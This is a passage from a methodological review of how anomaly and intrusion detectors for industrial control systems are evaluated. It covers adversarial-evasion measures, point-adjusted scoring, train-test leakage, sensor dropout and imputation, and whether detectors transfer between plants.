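Between a tenth and a sixth of the apparent evasions may not have been real evasions. The researchers report that both networks looked about twice as robust without the filter, which is a surprisingly large difference for a median. Even if the filter had removed only the largest changes, removing 15% of the samples would have moved the median only to about the 42nd percentile of the unfiltered values. The medians with and without the filter may therefore differ for other reasons too.

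The researchers conclude that the convolutional network is more robust, but this depends on the measure. The attack needed larger changes to fool it, yet succeeded more often, on about 64% of the four million abnormal samples after filtering, compared with 60% for the LSTM. ER excludes every sample that the attack failed to disguise, even though the detector was most robust on those. The researchers had also rescaled each channel around its average, so ‖x‖ measures how far a sample lies from average conditions, and an ER of 0.6 does not mean that the readings changed by 60%.

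The support models make mistakes too, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.78. A change designed for a neural network may also fool the decision trees, and the filter would then discard a real evasion. For this reason, Perales Gómez and colleagues recommend support models that differ greatly from the detector, and they acknowledge that a different choice could change the result.

More basically, the objection applies only when the altered values also control the plant. They did in Kravchik and Shabtai's test, but Zizzo and colleagues' attacker altered only what the detector received. In that case, even perfectly normal readings are a successful evasion. Replay is the clearest example, because a support model would classify every replayed sample as normal and the filter would discard it.

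Chebolu and colleagues avoid this problem by judging attacks by their consequences rather than by how the data looks. On their hydraulic test rig, the attacker changes only the reported readings, not the true condition of the equipment. They count a failure only if a correct diagnosis becomes falsely reassuring and the detector raises no alarm. The attack that caused the most false reassurance would have ranked first in a test that counted only wrong diagnoses, but under this rule it was not very dangerous because it set off the alarm in at least 94.8% of cases.

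### One alarm counted as a hundred

Even with realistic data, a detector's score can depend heavily on how researchers count detections. Some papers on time-series anomalies use point adjustment, which counts every moment of a labelled anomaly as caught if the detector flags any one of them. This has some merit, since an operator may need only one alarm to start investigating.

Suppose a 1,000-second recording contains one 100-second attack. The detector flags one second of the attack and nine seconds of normal operation.

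| | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 1 | 9 | 99 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| With adjustment | 100 | 9 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The detector flagged 1% of the attack and 1% of normal operation, as random alarms would on average. Longer attacks inflate the adjusted F1 even more. If all of WADI's attacks lasted eleven minutes, about their average length, a detector that flagged 1% of seconds at random would almost certainly flag part of every attack, and its adjusted F1 would be about 0.92.

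Point adjustment can also hide the damage from an adversarial perturbation. If an attacker suppressed 99 of 100 correct alarms during an attack, the adjusted score would not change. Counting every sample separately can instead make a detector look worse than it is. Blakely, whose results use this stricter count, warns that the share of disturbed samples flagged is not the share of disturbances noticed. A neural detector that flagged 12% of those samples might still have alerted an operator to every disturbance. A robustness study should therefore report both counts and the number of false alarms.

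Which method ranks best can also depend on the score used. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes work at RWTH Aachen University on ways of sorting continuous readings into categories before looking for anomalies. One method had the best accuracy, another had the best recall, and a third did best on scores that combine detection with timing. A plant operator comparing products needs to know which score each vendor optimised.

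### Leakage between training and test data

Plant readings change slowly, so neighbouring windows are nearly identical. If researchers shuffle the windows before splitting them into training and test sets, many test windows will have a near-copy in the training set. This is called leakage, and it lets a model score well by memorising the training data. The tests of ten detectors in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* are open to this criticism.

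*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, from November 2026, measured how much the train-test split matters. The dataset had 1,529 half-second windows of power-grid measurements and network traffic. The researchers used four evaluation methods to test how well a random forest could distinguish normal operation from five kinds of attack.

| How the researchers split the data | Macro-F1 |
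|---|---|
| Shuffled windows | 0.96 |
| Whole blocks of time | 0.93 |
| Training on the past and testing on the next period, at eight points in time | 0.88 on average |
| Training on the first 75% and testing on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Keeping blocks of time together removed the near-copies and lowered the score by only 0.03. The larger losses came from drift, because conditions late in a recording differ from those earlier. The last figure comes from a single split, so the average of 0.88 is a better estimate, though the worst of the eight test periods scored 0.77.

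The researchers compared shuffled and time-ordered tests for five types of model, and every type scored between 0.05 and 0.12 lower in the time-ordered test. A network that took several windows in sequence as input had the best shuffled score, 0.99, and the biggest fall, to 0.87. The four nonlinear models were within 0.03 of one another in the time-ordered test, so the choice of split affected the scores more than the choice between those models. Anyone choosing a model by its shuffled score would have picked the sequence network for performance it did not keep in the time-ordered test.

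Even the time-ordered scores may be too high. Each kind of attack came from a separate recording, and splitting each recording by time puts part of it in both the training and test data, so the model could have learned to recognise the recording instead of the attack. The two most informative features were the number of network packets and their total length, which could easily differ between recordings for reasons unrelated to the attacks.

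Blakely's evaluation has a related weakness, because the normal test samples and the data used to set the alarm thresholds came from the same period as the training data. Blakely did not measure the resulting bias, but a model usually fits data it has already seen better than new data, so the real number of false alarms could well exceed three a day.

### Windows that are not independent

Overlapping windows can make a small experiment look like a large one. Blakely's April plan had 50 hour-long disturbance episodes for every combination of detector, disturbance, tier and limit setting. A 25-minute window would slide across each episode and produce about 70 scores, or about 3,500 for each combination. Consecutive windows share about 96% of their data, so the number of independent observations is closer to 50 than to 3,500.

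If a detector caught half of 3,500 independent cases, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 14 points if it caught half of 50. A five-point gap between two detectors would look decisive with 3,500 cases but could easily be due to chance with 50.

Recordings such as SWaT contain hundreds of thousands of rows but only a few dozen attacks. Studies often report only the number of samples, which can make a difference of one or two attacks between detectors look far more certain than it is. Blakely recognised this and planned to test statistical significance on the 50 episodes, with the window-level results only for reference.

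### What intruders are known to have done

In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that intruders were using AI against industrial controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes intruders who look for poorly protected controllers reachable from the internet and use AI-generated scripts that can read and change a controller's memory and programs. The agencies think the activity is probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They also say AI has greatly reduced the skill and time needed to write such tools.

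According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), the warning followed earlier US alerts about Iranian hackers and exposed industrial systems. In early August, suspected Iranian state-backed hackers were also reported to have targeted water systems in several states.

The advisory mentions a much simpler kind of evasion than FGSM or PGD, in which the intruders disguise their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools so that security teams will overlook them. Neither the advisory nor Infosecurity Magazine's report describes anyone using gradients to fool a learned detector at a working plant. Tariq and colleagues found the weakness in a deployed satellite detector through research, not because of an intrusion.

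This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful evasion raises no alarm and companies seldom publish data on attacks. It does suggest securing controllers before defending detectors against these attacks, since an intruder who can reach a controller that still has its default password has little need to calculate perturbations. The agencies recommend removing controllers from the internet, installing security updates, restricting access and watching for connections from unfamiliar computers. Restricting read access also matters because recordings of normal operation were most of what Erba and colleagues' black-box attacker needed.

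A laboratory attack that the University of British Columbia publicised in November 2026 also worked without gradients. UBC Science's *UBC researchers uncover new cyber threat to water and energy networks* (2026) describes an attacker who controls a router between a plant and its cloud-based control system. The attacker cannot read the encrypted messages, but can infer from their timing and size which ones are probably important, and blocks a small fraction of them. The linked preprint dates from December 2023.

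The researchers tested the attack on two models of SUTD's water-treatment testbed, both with a simulated physical process. In one test it delayed the pumping of clean water by about 15 minutes, and in another it left a valve open more than nine minutes too long. The attack detectors tested did not flag it. As defences, the researchers suggest making message sizes and timing less predictable and giving critical messages an alternative route.

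The attacker in this study blocked messages and never falsified a reading, so a budget ε on the size of each change would not describe the attack. A detector in the cloud would have missing or outdated readings where messages were blocked, so sensor dropout is a closer test of this threat than FGSM or PGD.

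## What happens when sensors go missing

Even without an attack, detectors often have to work with missing readings because sensors wear out, network links drop and maintenance crews switch equipment off. Zhevnenko and colleagues used records from turbogenerators at nuclear plants. Every channel in these records lacked a value in at least half of the rows, so they had to fill the gaps before they could test any detector.

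*Deep Generative model with Hierarchical Latent Factors for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) points out that the public benchmarks all assume perfect data. Its detector kept a high F1 on server data when up to 90% of the data was hidden during training, but the test did not hide data while the detector was running.

### Four kinds of fault

Scattered gaps are isolated missing readings, such as when a network occasionally drops a message. Block loss removes one or more channels for a continuous stretch. A stuck sensor keeps reporting its last value, and a drifting sensor's readings move gradually away from the true value.

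| Fault | How tests simulate it |
|---|---|
| Scattered gaps | Delete values at random, separately in each channel |
| Block loss | Delete a continuous stretch from several channels, or set whole channels to zero |
| Stuck value | Repeat a channel's last value for part of the window |
| Drift | Add a constant offset, or multiply the readings by a factor that changes over time |

*Graph Spatiotemporal Process for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection with Missing Values* (2024) simulated scattered gaps in SWaT and WADI by deleting 10%, 30% or 50% of the values. Such gaps are usually the easiest to handle because a tank's level, for example, hardly changes from one second to the next, so a missing value can be roughly estimated from the neighbouring readings.

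Losing a block of sensors at once is harder to handle, and the lost sensors are often related. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) notes that a power interruption can remove a whole section of a network. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) cites a case in which a low battery disturbed every temperature sensor on a buoy. A test that picks failed channels independently will rarely remove such a group, even though a detector would use those channels to check one another.

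It also matters whether the detector's input marks missing readings. An absent message is easy to detect, but a stuck sensor still sends plausible values. The forecasting model in *Latent Channel Completion* receives a list of the failed sensors, whereas the detectors in Zhevnenko and colleagues' test receive zeros that look like ordinary readings. Some methods can't run at all when values are missing, so *Precursor-of-Anomaly Detection for Irregular Time Series* (2023) could use only four of its comparison methods on such data.

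Drift is hard to simulate realistically. Zhevnenko and colleagues multiply each channel by a factor that grows linearly or logarithmically across the window, so the drift restarts in every window. A real sensor may drift for months, so its error within any one window would look like a constant offset.

They also apply the factor after rescaling each channel around its average, which makes the fault milder. Suppose a sensor averages 100 with a standard deviation of 2. If it reads 1% too high, a true value of 100 appears as 101, an error of half a standard deviation. But after rescaling, an average reading is 0, and multiplying it by 1.01 produces no error.

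### What replaces a lost reading

Suppose two sensors normally agree, the anomaly score is the difference between their readings, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. Both are reading 1.2 when one fails. The table shows the score for three ways of replacing the lost reading.

| What is happening | Score with both sensors working | Log zero | Hold the last value | Copy the other sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
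| Both should read 1.2 | 0 | 1.2, alarm | 0 | 0 |
| The process moves, and both should read 1.8 | 0 | 1.8, alarm | 0.6, alarm | 0 |
| The working sensor reads 1.2, and the lost one should read 2.0 | 0.8, alarm | 1.2, alarm | 0 | 0 |

Logging zero causes a false alarm immediately, and the alarm keeps sounding, so it is correct in the last row only by accident. Holding the last value works until the process moves to 1.8. Copying the other sensor never causes a false alarm, but it always keeps the score at zero, so it hides any real divergence. No replacement can restore the comparison, because the detector no longer has two independent readings.

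Filling in a zero for a missing reading can do less harm in rescaled data, where zero stands for the average. If both sensors had been at 0.3 when one failed, a zero would have given a score of 0.3 and no alarm. A dropout test that uses rescaled zeros therefore makes only a small change to channels that stay near their average. But for a pump that runs 70% of the time, a zero would mean the pump is 70% on, which is a reading an on/off pump never gives.

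Another option is to leave the missing reading out of the score. *NV-Tesseract-AD* (2026) does this so that its detector will not mistake a lost sensor for a fault in the machine. In the example, the detector would rightly give no score. With a third sensor, it could still compare the remaining two. Operators would need a separate warning about the outage, because the attacker in the University of British Columbia study did harm by blocking messages, and a detector that skips gaps would ignore the main sign of such an attack.

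### Fourteen detectors, with no recalibration

Zhevnenko and colleagues published the broadest test of these faults in February 2026. They ran 14 detectors on seven datasets: SWaT, WADI, the fault version of Tennessee Eastman, SKAB (a water-circulation testbed with eight sensors), SMD (monitoring data from 28 servers) and two private sets of records, one from a steam turbine and one from turbogenerators.

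The faults were random noise, linear and logarithmic drift, and the loss of a random 10% of channels. The researchers also set channels to zero one at a time to find which mattered most. The table gives the F1 scores of four detectors on SWaT with and without noise.

| Detector | Uses a learned graph | Unaltered | With noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBAD | Yes | 0.804 | 0.677 | −16% |
| STGAT-MAD | Yes | 0.759 | 0.680 | −10% |
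| USAD | No | 0.763 | 0.755 | −1% |
| MTAD-GAT | Yes | 0.762 | 0.756 | −0.8% |

Choosing a detector by its F1 on unaltered SWaT data would have led to the wrong choice for a noisy plant. GDN had the best score, 0.815, but it fell steeply after modest noise was added. GBAD had the second-best score, which dropped by a sixth. GANF scored only slightly lower than those two on unaltered data and stayed close to its original score with noise. THOC's score hardly changed on Tennessee Eastman but fell by between 45% and 70% on SWaT and WADI.

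The extra errors seem to have been mostly false alarms, at least for GBAD. Zhevnenko and colleagues give its recall as about 0.84. If that figure comes from the noisy data, precision was about 0.57, so more than four in ten alarms were false. *DAICS* (2020) had found a similar problem with random noise added to the same kind of data. Under strong noise, a convolutional network flagged everything as an anomaly. Results from noise tests should therefore include false alarms as well as attacks detected.

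Drift caused the most severe failure. GANF had the joint-best F1 on unaltered SKAB data, 0.87, but its score fell towards zero under a small logarithmic drift. On SWaT, the same kind of drift reduced GANF's F1 only from 0.795 to 0.783.

GANF's near-zero F1 on SKAB means that it raised almost no correct alarms. This is odd, because a density model should assign drifting readings a low probability and raise false alarms. Slightly more than half of the SKAB test readings are anomalous, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.69. Zhevnenko and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's assumption that the plant behaves steadily, but that doesn't explain why it raised so few alarms. A numerical fault in the probability calculation is another possible cause. For an operator, a detector that stops raising alarms is worse than one that raises too many, because nobody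 would know that it had failed.

The researchers also tried to make GANF faster by replacing its learned graph with a fixed one, which raised its F1 on unaltered SWaT data by 0.5% to 1%. Under logarithmic drift, however, the faster version's F1 fell by 0.07 to 0.08, compared with about 0.01 for the original. If they had tested only on unaltered data, the fixed graph would have looked better and they would have missed its main weakness. They also tried replacing the normalising flow with a simpler Gaussian model, and F1 fell from about 0.75 without drift to 0.57 at the strongest drift.

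### Drift and dropout together

Real faults can coincide, so Zhevnenko and colleagues combined drift with dropout on the server data. They averaged the results over five random sets of failed channels, each containing 10% of the total.

| Detector | Unaltered F1 | F1 with drift and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| MLPREC | 0.701 | 0.707 |

Both changes are too small to be statistically significant. The researchers conclude that combined faults do about as much harm as the worse of the two would alone. This is a broad conclusion to draw from two detectors that hardly reacted to either fault and were tested on data from computers rather than a plant.

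The average may also hide a serious weakness. When the researchers set the server channels to zero one at a time, performance fell sharply at the same channel for all three detectors examined, including TimesNet and MLPREC. A random 10% of channels has a one-in-ten chance of including that channel. If each random set applied to the whole test, there was about a 59% chance that none of the five sets included it. A plant operator should therefore test the loss of each channel separately as well as random losses. With 51 channels, the separate tests take only 51 runs.

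### The advice to prefer graph models

Zhevnenko and colleagues recommend graph models for systems whose sensors often drop out, but they give limited evidence for this. The idea is reasonable because a graph model could use the surviving channels to make up for a lost one. However, the paper's main text has few results for dropout alone, and the example in its abstract is the SWaT noise test, in which the graph models GBAD and STGAT-MAD lost far more performance than USAD, which has no graph.

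We also can't learn much from the tests that set single channels to zero. On SWaT, the performance of GDN and GANF hardly changed, and GBAD's dipped for a few channels. All three use learned graphs, so the tests didn't compare them with other kinds of detector. Losing one channel out of 51 is also much milder than losing 10% of them.

The steam turbine results, which the researchers also cite, are not enough to recommend graph-based detectors in general. The turbine's records have many gaps and long anomalies, and STGAT-MAD, which uses a graph, did best on them with an F1 of 0.543. But LSTM-VAE, which uses no graph, came second with 0.50, and the other five detectors with graphs scored between 0.384 and 0.411. The researchers had also filled the gaps with the last known values before the test, so none of the detectors had to deal with missing readings directly.

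*Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines a graph of the BATADAL water network with measures of how far the readings violate conservation of mass and energy. The detector's F1 was 0.979 with all sensors working and 0.965 with a random 10% of them hidden.

Such a small loss is encouraging, and the model's design helps to explain it. The water network has many more junctions than sensors, so the model routinely estimates conditions at unmeasured junctions from their neighbours, and a lost sensor adds a few more junctions to estimate. However, the model was trained on labelled attacks, which most plants don't have. Homaei and colleagues also write that methods without graphs decline sharply when sensors fail, but they give no figures for those methods. Their result shows that one graph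 model can tolerate missing sensors, but not whether the graph is the reason.

### A result attributed to the wrong machine

Zhevnenko and colleagues report that turning off a single bad channel raised GBAD's F1 from about 0.38 to 0.58, a 54% improvement. They attribute this result to the turbogenerator data, but their baseline scores suggest otherwise. Two other results have the same problem.

| Detector | Starting F1 given for the turbogenerator | Turbogenerator baseline | Steam-turbine baseline |
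|---|---|---|---|
| GBAD | 0.38 | 0.920 | 0.384 |
| TimesNet | 0.20 | 0.893 | 0.19 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.407 | 0.935 | 0.407 |

All three starting scores match the steam turbine baselines and are far from the turbogenerator ones, so the text probably mixes up the two machines. This matters because most detectors worked well on the turbogenerators but barely worked on the steam turbine, even before the researchers added any faults. TimesNet's reported fall from about 0.20 to 0.17 under noise, for example, is therefore weak evidence about robustness.

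The improvement from removing a channel may also be partly luck. The steam-turbine data have 70 channels, and 54% is the largest gain the researchers found. They needed labelled anomalies to measure it, and the record covers only two operating periods. The advice is still sensible, because a channel that behaves differently in the training and test periods can do more harm than good, and engineers can look for such channels before they install a detector.

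### Filling gaps can hide an anomaly

Imputation is the usual remedy for missing readings. Nater and Khayati (2025) observe in *ImputeGAP* that imputation software often can't simulate realistic gaps or account for how the filled values affect later analysis. For a detector, that effect can matter more than the accuracy of the filled values.

Park, Yun and colleagues argue in *Don't Just Impute, Detect* (October 2026) that a standard imputation model learns to minimise its average error on normal data, so it fills each gap in the sensor readings with the most likely normal values. If a tank begins to overflow during a sensor outage, the model will fill in an ordinary water level. It may also smooth away the part of the anomaly that the sensors did record. If the filled-in values fit poorly with the readings on either side of the gap, they can also cause false alarms.

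Park and colleagues tested this on server and spacecraft data by deleting continuous blocks. In their main comparison, they deleted 40% of each window from one server's records. They compared an unassisted detector, which received zeros in the gaps, with detectors assisted by several imputation methods. CSDI, an existing method, generates missing values by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. TADR, their own method, works similarly but also learns from the detector's scores on artificial anomalies to avoid smoothing away real ones. The table includes all the normal readings, plus the 2,643 anomalous readings that were missing from between a quarter and half of the windows covering them.

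| | Zeros in the gaps | CSDI | TADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous readings detected | 34.4% | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| Normal readings flagged | 2.7% | 5.6% | 3.7% |

These results only partly support the argument. CSDI, which used no information about the detector, more than doubled the share of anomalies caught but also doubled the number of false alarms. Another standard method, iTransformer, also improved detection significantly. Only TIMBA did worse than leaving zeros in the gaps. Its recall was 0.822 and its precision 0.332, so its main problem was false alarms rather than erased anomalies.

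The best evidence that imputation can erase anomalies comes from a version of TADR trained in the standard way. It had a recall of 0.313, compared with 0.787 for the full method. But CSDI, which has the same network design and a similar training aim, did much better than this version. Standard imputation can evidently erase anomalies, but how often it does so seems to depend on details of the training.

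TADR's advantage over CSDI nearly disappeared when Park and colleagues used all the servers. Compared with leaving zeros in the gaps, TADR raised F1 by 0.090 to 0.108 and CSDI by 0.087 to 0.093. TADR brought no gain on the two spacecraft datasets or on a second set of server data. It helped two detectors that use reconstruction error as their anomaly score, but not Anomaly Transformer, which calculates its score differently.

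TADR's benefit shrank sharply with fewer channels. It raised F1 by 0.356 with all 38 channels of the single server and by 0.168 with six, but the gain was no longer statistically significant with three or fewer. This fits the physical argument for trusting detectors, because a plant with several overlapping measurements has more data from which to reconstruct a lost one.

A real outage could be harder than this test. Park and colleagues drew new gaps for each overlapping window, so a reading missing from one window was usually present in others. When a real sensor fails, its readings are missing from every window that covers the outage. The gain was still 0.300 in a separate run without overlapping windows, but they make no claim about anomalies that no sensor recorded. They also chose each method's threshold to give the best F1 on labelled test data, which a working plant could not do.

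A good detection score doesn't prove that the values filled in for missing readings are accurate. When Park and colleagues cut TADR's calculation to two steps, its error on readings that had never been missing rose more than thirtyfold, yet its F1 fell only from 0.710 to 0.695. Operators' screens should therefore mark which values are estimates, even if the detector works well with them.

### Eight faults in forecasting models

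SensorFault-Bench (Windmann and colleagues, May 2026) tests a wider range of faults than the other studies, but it tests forecasting models, not anomaly detectors. Its datasets cover air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic. The benchmark adds one of eight faults to a model's input and measures how much the forecasting error grows. The faults include noise, spikes, drift, stuck sensors, missing data and timing errors. Their severity varies at random, and most affect up to half of the channels.

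The benchmark simulates missing data by repeating every channel's last value for up to about half of the input window, so models never receive an actual gap. This is in effect the "hold the last value" method from the two-sensor example, applied to the whole plant.

Models that were accurate on clean data were not always the best under faults. On the wind-turbine data, two models slightly outperformed a recurrent network on clean data, but the recurrent network had the lowest error under its worst fault. On the road-traffic data, the model with the lowest error on clean data had the second-largest relative increase in error under faults. Noise and other changes to values did the most harm on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, while stuck and missing readings did the most harm on the other two datasets.

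The size of the increase also depends on what the model forecasts. The table shows the error of a simple linear model forecasting six hours ahead on the transformer data. Both rows use the same seven input channels and the same set of faults.

| Forecast | Clean error | Error under the worst fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven channels | 0.261 | 0.333 | 1.27 |
| Oil temperature only | 0.018 | 0.112 | 6.19 |

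The oil-temperature model looks far more fragile by the ratio, mostly because its clean error was so small. The errors themselves come from different forecasts, so they aren't directly comparable. Windmann and colleagues therefore report both the ratio and the error. Studies of detectors should do the same, because a detector that keeps 99% of its F1 is still a poor choice if that F1 was low to begin with.

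These rankings may not carry over to detectors. SensorFault-Bench compares each forecast with the true future value, so a model does well if it ignores a faulty sensor. A forecasting detector compares its forecast with the reading it receives. If a sensor sticks at 1.2 while the process moves to 1.8, and the detector correctly forecasts 1.8, the error of 0.6 would exceed a threshold of 0.5 and raise an alarm. Better forecasting would make this alarm more likely. The alarm would be useful if it led someone to repair the sensor, but operators could also mistake it for a sign of an attack.

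### Whether tolerance of faults predicts tolerance of attacks

The available evidence suggests that a detector that copes with lost and noisy sensors often doesn't cope with an attacker. Two of the detectors that hardly reacted to noise in Zhevnenko and colleagues' tests had done badly against gradient-based changes in earlier tests by Tariq and colleagues. They also attacked both detectors without using their internals, by calculating the changes on a simpler substitute model. The table gives F1 scores.

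| Detector | Random noise | PGD, full access | PGD, substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTAD-GAT | 0.762 to 0.756 (SWaT) | 0.999 to 0.665 (servers) | 0.999 to 0.749 (servers) |
| MSCRED | Changed by less than 0.2% (Tennessee Eastman) | 0.890 to 0.492 (synthetic data) | 0.890 to 0.655 (synthetic data) |

The comparison is rough because the two teams used different data and trained the detectors separately. For instance, MTAD-GAT might have been more sensitive to noise on the server data. But the pattern matches Goodfellow and colleagues' results for image classifiers trained on random noise.

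There is also some evidence that training against adversarial inputs affects tolerance of faults. Windmann and colleagues trained forecasting models on inputs altered by PGD. This made the models more tolerant of faults on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, where noise had been the main problem, but less tolerant on the traffic data, where stuck and missing readings did the most harm. The pattern held in three separate training runs. PGD makes small changes to many values, so it probably prepares a model for noise better than for the complete loss of a channel.

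In *ARTA*, Hojjati and Armanfard (2026) trained a detector alongside a second network that looked for the moments whose removal would disturb the detector most. Under sudden spikes and drifting noise, the detector's performance declined more slowly than that of three others. This again suggests that preparing for the worst case can help with ordinary faults. *ARTA* does not test the detector against FGSM or PGD attacks.

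None of these studies tests the same detector on the same plant data against both sensor dropout and gradient-based changes, as a direct answer would require. Windmann and colleagues left adversarial inputs out of their scores because such inputs, unlike sensor faults, depend on the model under test. Homaei and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their graph model against attackers who adapt to it.

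Some ways of tolerating faults could make attacks harder to detect. In the example with two sensors, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would prevent the false alarm when the process moved to 1.8 and the lost sensor stayed at 1.2, but the detector would also miss a real difference of 0.6 when both sensors were working. Imputation carries a similar risk because it gives the surviving channels more influence over the score. Park and colleagues warn that someone who tampered with those channels might be able to skew the imputed values and get past the detector. They suggest limiting how much the system relies on imputed values. An operator could also assume that the detector covers less of the plant during an outage and check the affected equipment by other means.

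## Whether a detector works at a plant it was not trained on

Moving a detector to another plant changes every channel of its input at once, whereas losing a sensor changes only one. Papers often use the word "generalises" for any of four different claims about a detector, and evidence for an easy claim gives little support for a harder one.

| Claim | What carries over | What the new setting must supply |
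|---|---|---|
| Same plant at a later time | Model and threshold | Nothing |
| Another machine of the same type | Model and threshold | Nothing |
| Same method retrained at another plant | Only the algorithm | A full record of normal operation |
| Same trained model at another plant | The model, and perhaps the threshold | At least a way to match up the channels |

Most of the published evidence comes from retraining a method at another plant. This is not plant transfer, because nothing learned at the old plant carries over.

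### The same plant at a later time

Every detector has to work on data recorded after its training data, and this alone can lower its score, as the time-ordered tests on power-grid data showed.

Alnegheimish, He and colleagues (2025), in *M2AD*, trained a forecasting detector on the earlier data of each machine and tested it on the later data. The detector converts each sensor's forecasting error into a p-value p_k, the probability of an error at least that extreme in normal operation. It then combines the sensors, each with a weight λ_k:

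S = −2 · Σ λ_k · ln p_k

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold fitted to that machine's own normal data. On records from 28 computer servers, its F1 was 0.913 with the fitted threshold and 0.258 with a textbook threshold that assumes the sensors are independent.

The researchers also ran the detector on ten months of data from 130 pieces of equipment at two Amazon warehouses. They had no exact record of faults, so they counted an alarm as correct if a work order for the machine followed one to seven days later.

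| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms, Amazon's existing rules | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct alarms, M2AD | 35.3% | 26.9% |
| Work orders that M2AD predicted | 17.4% | 44.8% |

This is an improvement, but about two-thirds of the alarms at the better site still were not followed by a work order within a week. Site A also had about six times as many breakdown orders as Site B, so an alarm there was more likely to precede one by chance.

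When a sensor fails, M2AD can leave its term out of the sum. With ten sensors of weight 1, S averages 20 in normal operation, and dropping one sensor lowers the average to 18. If the threshold stays the same, the detector becomes slightly less sensitive. The forecasting network also uses the lost sensor's readings to predict the others, so someone still has to decide what to use as input in their place. Alnegheimish and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs retraining when the new data no longer resemble the training data, as usually happens at a new plant.

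### Another machine of the same type

Machines of the same design can differ in wear, calibration and surroundings. In *Cross-Machine Anomaly Detection Leveraging Pretrained Time-series Model* (April 2026), Li, Sano and colleagues tested how much these differences matter, using three nominally identical conveyor-belt machines. They trained detectors on normal records from two of the machines and tested them on 900 normal and 100 abnormal records from the third, whose faults had different causes.

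Detectors that used the raw signals failed completely, flagging a healthy machine of the same design as faulty. Their F1 stayed at about 0.18, which is the score for flagging all 1,000 records. No threshold tried between the 90th and 100th percentile of the training scores helped.

The researchers then used MOMENT, a time-series model pretrained on a large collection of series from fields such as healthcare, engineering and finance. MOMENT turns each record into 1,024 numbers, called features. They used labelled records from the two training machines to pick the 100 features that best separated normal from abnormal records, and another 100 that best identified the machine. Only nine features were on both lists, so they treated the first 100 as independent of the machine and kept them.

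With these features, Isolation Forest, which flags records that are easy to separate from the rest, reached an F1 between 0.6 and 0.7, better than with all 1,024 features. An autoencoder generalised poorly with every kind of input, which is discouraging because many plant detectors are autoencoders.

The cause of the improvement is less certain than the improvement itself. Two random selections of 100 features from 1,024 would share about ten, so an overlap of nine means the chosen features were about as tied to the machine's identity as any others. The gain may have come simply from keeping features that respond to faults. Finding those features required 2,000 labelled abnormal records, which few plants have.

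A detector with an F1 of 0.65 would also be hard to use in practice. If precision and recall were both 0.65, it would flag 35 of the 900 normal records. At that rate, on a machine where one cycle in a thousand is abnormal, it would raise about 60 false alarms for every real one. A buyer should therefore run the detector on local normal data before trusting its alarms, even on a nominally identical machine.

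### The same method retrained at another plant

In *IPAL*, an early study of this question, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2021) surveyed 53 industrial intrusion detectors and found no fundamental reason why most of them should work in only one industry. They built a common data format that let the same detector code run on recordings from different plants, and retrained three detectors that had originally used SWaT.

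PASAD is the single-channel detector that Erba and Tippenhauer fooled with constant readings. TABOR models how actuators affect one sensor, and Seq2Seq-NN forecasts many channels together. The new datasets were WADI and HAI. HAI comes from a testbed that includes a boiler for power generation. The table gives the number of attacks detected.

| Detector | SWaT, first stage | WADI, first stage | HAI, boiler |
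|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 9 | 4 | Flagged most of the recording |
| PASAD | 6 | 2 | 2, with 22 false alarms |
| Seq2Seq-NN | 10, with 17 false alarms | 8 | 2, with 5 false alarms |

Wolsing and colleagues conclude that Seq2Seq-NN generalises. That conclusion is fair for WADI, another water plant, but weakly supported for the boiler, where the method detected two attacks. They describe the boiler data as noisier and less repetitive, which made it hard for all three methods.

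Newer methods also tend to perform worse on WADI than on SWaT. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, from March 2026, fits a separate linear model to each plant's normal data and raises an alarm when the pattern of forecasting errors changes. The detector's F1 was 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI.

The gap is probably due to WADI being a harder dataset, partly because attacks make up a smaller share of it. The detector and the four methods it was compared with, which included PCA and GDN, all fell by between 0.22 and 0.26. The detector's developers give two other reasons for the gap, but neither explains much of it. The first is that WADI has only 15 attacks, three of which stay within the normal noise. If the attacks were equally long, missing those three entirely would limit recall to 0.80, but the actual recall was 0.505. The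 second is that the forecasting errors on WADI depart slightly from the bell-shaped distribution that the method assumes, but the four comparison methods lost just as much.

*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of detection methods, also notes that performance is systematically lower on WADI than on SWaT, and relates this to how well models generalise. But researchers normally train a new model for WADI, so the difference can't measure how well a model trained on SWaT would work at another plant.

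In the digital-twin study, the five methods ranked in the same order at both plants, but Zhevnenko and colleagues found that the ranking of detector families changed completely between SWaT and WADI. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), a convolutional network beat PCA on SWaT (F1 of 0.416 against 0.348) but lost to it on WADI (0.289 against 0.328).

*Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches* (Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek, 2026) trained five networks on each of six datasets. Every model scored nearly perfectly on three network traffic datasets, so those scores don't help in choosing between models. The two datasets of plant readings distinguish the models much better.

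| Model | F1 on SWaT | F1 on BATADAL |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.339 | 0.620 |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 0.315 | 0.252 |
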